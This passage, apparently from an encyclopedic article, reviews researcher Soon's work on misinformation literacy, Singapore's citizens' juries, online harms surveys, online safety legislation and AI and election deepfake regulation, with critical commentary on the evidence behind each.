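Soon and colleagues nevertheless wrote that existing literacy programmes were having an "observable positive impact" and should continue. Their evidence supports the narrower advice to use the slideshow more widely and to make simpler material for older people. The ministry that paid for the study also oversees the library board. Soon was Vice Chair of the Media Literacy Council, and the phase one report recommended reinforcing the council's programmes. These ties don't make the findings wrong, and the researchers published the programme's weaknesses, but an evaluation by outsiders with a control group would be more convincing.

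### What generative AI changes

The researchers finished collecting data in January 2021, almost two years before the release of ChatGPT. Soon and Goh thought then that crude fakes were a more pressing concern than deepfakes. They cited a 2020 Reuters Institute study of COVID-19 misinformation, in which almost 60% of the sample were simple manipulations, such as real photographs with false captions, and none were deepfakes.

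Some of the warning signs in the study are now much less useful. Of those who distrusted the doctored article, 40.5% pointed to its spelling errors, but anyone can now use AI to write a false article without any. Looking for staged photographs also helps less now that a convincing one takes seconds to generate. A polished fake could well fool more people than the clumsy one did in 2019, although people may also have become warier since. The survey's percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many people in Singapore would fall for a fake today.

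The advice to leave the page and check elsewhere has stayed more useful because it doesn't depend on the quality of the fake. A mismatched web address and a ministry that doesn't exist are still good reasons for suspicion, even when the text is fluent. The reluctance to correct others may have become a bigger problem, since people who wait until they are completely sure will speak up less often as fakes get harder to identify.

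## Work on citizen engagement, online safety and generative AI

While studying false information, Soon also worked on ways for citizens to take part in making policy. Her more recent policy work is mostly about online safety and AI, and in it she proposes laws and other measures.

### The Citizens' Jury on diabetes

A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people who study a policy question, debate it and send recommendations to the body that convened them. Unlike a focus group, which mainly collects opinions, it hears evidence first and must agree on proposals. Singapore's first citizens' jury was about diabetes, which the prime minister had made a national priority in a 2017 speech. The Ministry of Health ran it with IPS, using a model from South Australia, according to GovInsider's *South Australia's citizens' juries adopted by Singapore*.

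The jury worked for seven weeks, from November 2017 to January 2018, according to the Ministry of Health's *Citizens' Jury for the War on Diabetes*. Its question was how the community could help people avoid diabetes or manage it well. Soon (2024), in *How Can Citizens Participate Meaningfully in Singapore?*, counts 76 participants, while GovInsider gave 75 when the scheme began. The jurors heard experts in a courtroom format over four Saturdays and had access to data on the disease. ETHOS's *Partnering with the Public in the War on Diabetes* (2018) adds that they could also consult people with diabetes and their caregivers.

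At the closing session, Amy Khor, a senior minister of state for health, promised to pass on the recommendations unedited and to reply within three months. The title of Khor's *Closing remarks by Dr Amy Khor, Senior Minister of State for Health* dates the speech to January 2017, but this must be a mistake for 2018, because the jury had not yet met in January 2017. The ministry promised to answer the proposals and try them out where feasible, but did not promise to adopt them.

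The Ministry of Health's *Response to the Citizens' Jury for the War on Diabetes* (2024) covers education, a supportive environment, incentives and a social movement. On one item, public outreach to people in public housing estates, the ministry reported that the Health Promotion Board was taking exercise and nutrition programmes to neighbourhoods and workplaces and encouraging people to go for screening. It is hard to credit the jury with much of this, because screening was already a national programme and a government campaigning against diabetes would probably have promoted it anyway. Still, the ministry was reporting publicly on the jury's recommendations six years after the jury ended.

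Other citizens' panels followed in 2019, with 48 people discussing how to improve recycling at home and 55 discussing work-life harmony. A later panel discussed employment. In May 2021 IPS published a study of the method, co-written by Soon, which found that the panels had improved perceptions of the government's willingness to work with citizens on policy (Yuen, *Citizens' panels have improved perceptions of govt engagement efforts*, 2021). IPS had been a partner in the diabetes jury, so it had an interest in the result. Perceptions may also have improved even if the panels changed no policy.

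Soon suggested that panels could also discuss divisive subjects, such as how cyclists and motorists share the roads, or gender and identity. The earlier panels are weak evidence for this because almost everyone wants less diabetes and better recycling, so participants only had to agree on how to achieve them. People often disagree about the aim when the subject is gender and identity.

### What Singaporeans want done about online harms

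In 2026 Soon and five others published *Online Trust and Safety* (CRC Press), an edited guide to designing and governing safer online services. The first part covers building in safeguards from the start and recording where content comes from. The second covers detecting and analysing threats, and the third covers responding to them and limiting the damage. Topics in the 17 chapters include social media bots, safety tests for AI applications and help for sexually exploited children.

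Soon's own chapter, written with Chew Han Ei and Harkiran Kaur, is a policy toolkit for reducing digital threats. The three also wrote the ministry-funded working paper of November 2025, which contains detailed proposals and the research behind them.

For that paper, Chew and colleagues compared Singapore's regulations with the platforms' own rules and found 20 harms that both covered. They then held focus groups with 79 people, including young adults, parents, teachers and people from the technology industry. SG Her Empowerment, a non-profit, interviewed victims and their supporters, and a survey followed.

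The focus groups ranked child sexual exploitation, violent or terrorist content, and content supporting vice and organised crime as the worst of 12 harms. Survey respondents most consistently rated sexual content shared without consent, the promotion of dangerous behaviour, and targeted harassment as severe. People judged severity mainly by how badly a harm hurt individuals and how vulnerable the victims were.

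About 60% of respondents had experienced online harms in the previous year. Respondents thought the most useful remedies were laws that hold perpetrators to account and faster removal of harmful content and accounts by social media companies. These ratings show which measures the public would support, not which ones work. The researchers suspected that asking about remedies had made people more hopeful, since 54.3% then said online safety would improve.

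The paper sorts its recommendations into three groups. The table gives the main ones.

| Aim | Measure | Who would carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforce what works | Explain in several languages how to report harm and what happens next | The new Online Safety Commission |
| | Make deepfake pornography a specific crime | Lawmakers |
| | Tailor lessons about online harms to age and gender | Government agencies, industry and social service agencies |
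| | Review new threats in permanent working groups | Policymakers, platforms and non-governmental organisations |
| Fill the gaps | Publish clear guidelines on reporting and on how cases are assessed | Policymakers and platforms |
| | Publish response times and outcomes, and meet minimum standards | Platforms, under rules from the authorities |
| | Share anonymised cases and teaching materials nationally | Regulators, industry and social service agencies |
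| Prepare for new problems | Educate offenders who acted from ignorance | Schools, social services and the technology industry |
| | Agree with other countries on investigations and takedowns | Government |

The most contentious proposal is to make deepfake pornography a crime without requiring proof that the offender intended harm or knew of it. Existing laws on obscenity and harassment can already apply, but the researchers argue that they don't address how easily AI can produce such images in bulk. Dropping that requirement would make prosecution easier, but it could also make teenagers criminally liable for forwarding an image without understanding how it harms the person shown.

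The survey doesn't show how respondents who call deepfakes a severe harm think the law should treat intent. The paper's proposed education programmes for offenders could soften the effect on people who acted from ignorance, but they would be available only in suitable cases. In her own article that month, Soon wrote that the government was considering changes to the criminal law on AI-generated intimate images and child abuse material.

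She had argued for international action in an April 2025 commentary on child sexual exploitation, written with Chew and Lim Sun Sun. The three cited a regional police operation that had led to more than 400 arrests, 21 of them in Singapore, and argued that policing alone could not deal with abuse on this scale. The November paper proposes that cross-border agreements first cover clearly defined areas such as scams, child abuse material and sexual images shared without consent. This is a sensible place to start, since countries disagree much more about hate speech or false information.

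### Making the law easier to use

Soon has supported Singapore's online safety laws while arguing that the public needs help to understand them. Chew and Soon wrote *Online safety rules must be matched by public education* while Parliament was considering the bill that became the Online Safety (Miscellaneous Amendments) Act 2022. They called the bill part of a turning point in technology companies' liability. The Act lets the regulator order the removal of the most serious content, such as material promoting suicide or terrorism.

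By 2025, Singapore had at least six laws on online harms. In *Borrowing Berlo*, Chew, Soon and Chia (2025) proposed sorting them using David Berlo's 1960 model, which divides communication into sender, message, channel and receiver. A law against stalkers acts on the sender, a ban on election deepfakes acts on the message, rules for platforms act on the channel, and compensation for victims helps the receiver. The paper adds a fifth category, feedback, for the reports that platforms must give to regulators.

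The scheme explains what the laws are for but is less useful to a victim deciding which one to use. The Online Safety Act appears under message, channel and feedback, and the harassment law under both sender and receiver. The paper acknowledges the overlaps and recommends the model to officials planning public information, not for direct presentation to the public. It also says that many people hesitate to report because they don't know whether their case is serious enough, and sorting the laws by function doesn't help them judge this.

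One of the paper's examples, listed under the Online Safety Act as a case of regulating a channel, comes from Soon's earlier field of research. In October 2021 the regulator suspended the website licence of the group blog The Online Citizen because it had repeatedly failed to declare all its funding. The paper notes that this happened before the Act existed. The case is also a poor illustration of online safety law because the offence concerned funding, not harmful content.

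In late 2025 Parliament passed the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Bill. It provides for an Online Safety Commission to help victims quickly and lets them sue perpetrators for new civil wrongs, as Damazo-Santos explained in *Singapore targets online harms with new remedies, civil causes of action* (2025). The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026) contrasts the bill with earlier laws that focused on punishing offenders. Deepfake victims can now complain directly to a government body instead of only to a social media company.

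Soon welcomed the commission as a faster route to redress. In their November paper, she, Chew and Kaur say the commission should begin by explaining how to report harm. Several victims in the study had not known what would happen after they complained. One woman feared her name would reach the press. A lawyer said some judges treated naked photographs online as urgent while others did not. The researchers call most of these accounts anecdotal, but the accounts support the case for published criteria.

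However, a commission that acts within days may order content removed before it has properly heard from the person who posted it. Some complaints also depend heavily on context. In the focus groups, for example, people used "impersonation" for anything from a harmless prank to identity theft. Clear criteria would make decisions more consistent, but someone would still have to judge the difficult cases.

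### How platforms are designed

Soon has also looked at how platforms work, because reporting and removal come after the harm. In May 2025 Soon and Chew wrote about online videos becoming more extreme, in an article first published in the Chinese-language newspaper *Lianhe Zaobao*. The November working paper recommends three design changes: showing harmful content to fewer people, prompting users to think before they act, and giving young users safer settings.

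Young respondents supported such changes the least. Of those aged 55 and above, 79.5% thought building safety into social media services would be very or extremely helpful, compared with 61.7% of those aged 35 and below. The researchers suggest that older people, who often know less about the technology, may approve of every remedy. Parents and teachers in the focus groups said children get around parental controls, for instance by browsing in private mode. Settings for young users could also fail if children lie about their age.

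Another worry is that young people stop recognising online harm. Some told the researchers that trolls were a normal part of being online. Singapore Law Watch's *Non-consensual sexual content, promotion of risky actions among severe online harms* quotes Soon as saying in October 2025 that this could have long-term effects on them "without their knowledge".

Soon wants the authorities to set minimum standards for how quickly platforms respond, because voluntary effort has been uneven. Six large social media services had to submit safety reports in 2025, and she noted that some fell short in protecting children and handling users' complaints. Koh (2026) reports in *Measures rolled out in S'pore to keep online users, including teens, safe* that the government has since moved towards regulating design as well. It is considering a daily time limit for teenagers and restrictions on autoplay and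 infinite scroll, with legislation due in early 2027.

### Regulating generative AI

Soon made her first detailed proposals on AI in August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Soon and Tan (2023) reviewed Singapore's guidelines and found that companies could ignore them without penalty. They suggested legally requiring developers to protect the data they use, and setting baseline requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. They also wanted labels on chatbots and AI-generated content, and a right for people to challenge harmful decisions made by AI.

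The paper draws heavily on the European Union's AI Act, which it describes as passed in June 2023. European negotiators reached only a provisional agreement that December, so Soon and Tan were recommending an approach nobody had yet tried.

Soon and Tan acknowledged that small firms may lack the money or expertise to comply with their plan. Singapore had almost 600 AI start-ups at the time, but most of the companies that had tested its guidelines were large finance and technology firms. Soon and Tan wanted the government to consult more small firms. Consultation alone would not reduce the cost of complying, so the proposal would also need exemptions or financial help.

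In *Taming the new frontier*, a Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy article from around early 2024, Soon warned that too much regulation stifles innovation and too little leaves people to suffer the consequences. Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, has similarly warned that holding back innovation until regulation is perfect would also delay benefits such as better medical treatment. In *Speech at the Asia Tech x Summit Opening Gala*, he called for getting the most good out of AI while avoiding the worst.

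She also thought that many countries could agree on common rules, and cited the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which more than 40 countries had adopted. But those principles are broad and non-binding, so they are much easier to agree on than enforceable law. In 2025, Singapore still relied mainly on existing laws and voluntary guidelines (Harjani, 2025).

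### Deepfakes of election candidates

Elections were an exception to the voluntary approach. In their August 2024 working paper, Soon and Quek argued that AI had made deception cheap. A fake phone message in Joe Biden's voice, which reached thousands of American voters before a primary, cost US$150 to make. They also warned of the "liar's dividend", in which politicians dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. They wanted Singapore to regulate election deepfakes while allowing harmless uses such as entertainment, and to require campaigns to disclose AI-generated material. They proposed that chatbots direct voting questions to the Elections Department's website.

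The paper overstates its evidence when it lists the Biden message among deepfakes that "sway voters and election outcome". Its evidence covers how many people the fakes reached, such as the 4.7 million views of an Indonesian deepfake of the late president Suharto, but not how those people voted.

On 9 September 2024 the government introduced a bill to make it a crime, during an election, to publish or share realistic manipulated content that falsely shows a candidate saying or doing something. The bill also covers edits made without AI, whereas the working paper had defined deepfakes as products of machine learning. The broader rule makes sense because a skilfully cut video can mislead a voter as easily as a deepfake can.

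Soon called the bill "surgical" that day because it was limited to a specific offence and period. Other experts in the same article, Chin's *Bill to combat deepfakes during election timely despite challenges* (2024), were more cautious about what such laws can do. Mohan Kankanhalli, who directs the NUS AI Institute, supported legislation but said other countries had found it hard to enforce, partly because malicious intent is difficult to prove. Benjamin Ang of Nanyang Technological University said the law also needed help from platforms and people who think before they share.

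Two weeks later, Soon and Quek argued in a newspaper commentary that the bill should do more to make the origin of content clear. They pointed to Brazil, which required labels on AI-generated campaign material. They also wanted a planned code of practice to give technology companies a duty of care to their users and require them to work with researchers. Labels would help voters recognise AI material from honest campaigns, but people trying to deceive voters are the least likely to use them. Voters might even trust a fake more because it had no label.

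The bill became law in time for the general election of May 2025. In July, *Borrowing Berlo* reported no cases under the law. The law may have deterred people from making deepfakes of candidates, but it could also be that few people had planned to make any, or that the authorities had missed some.
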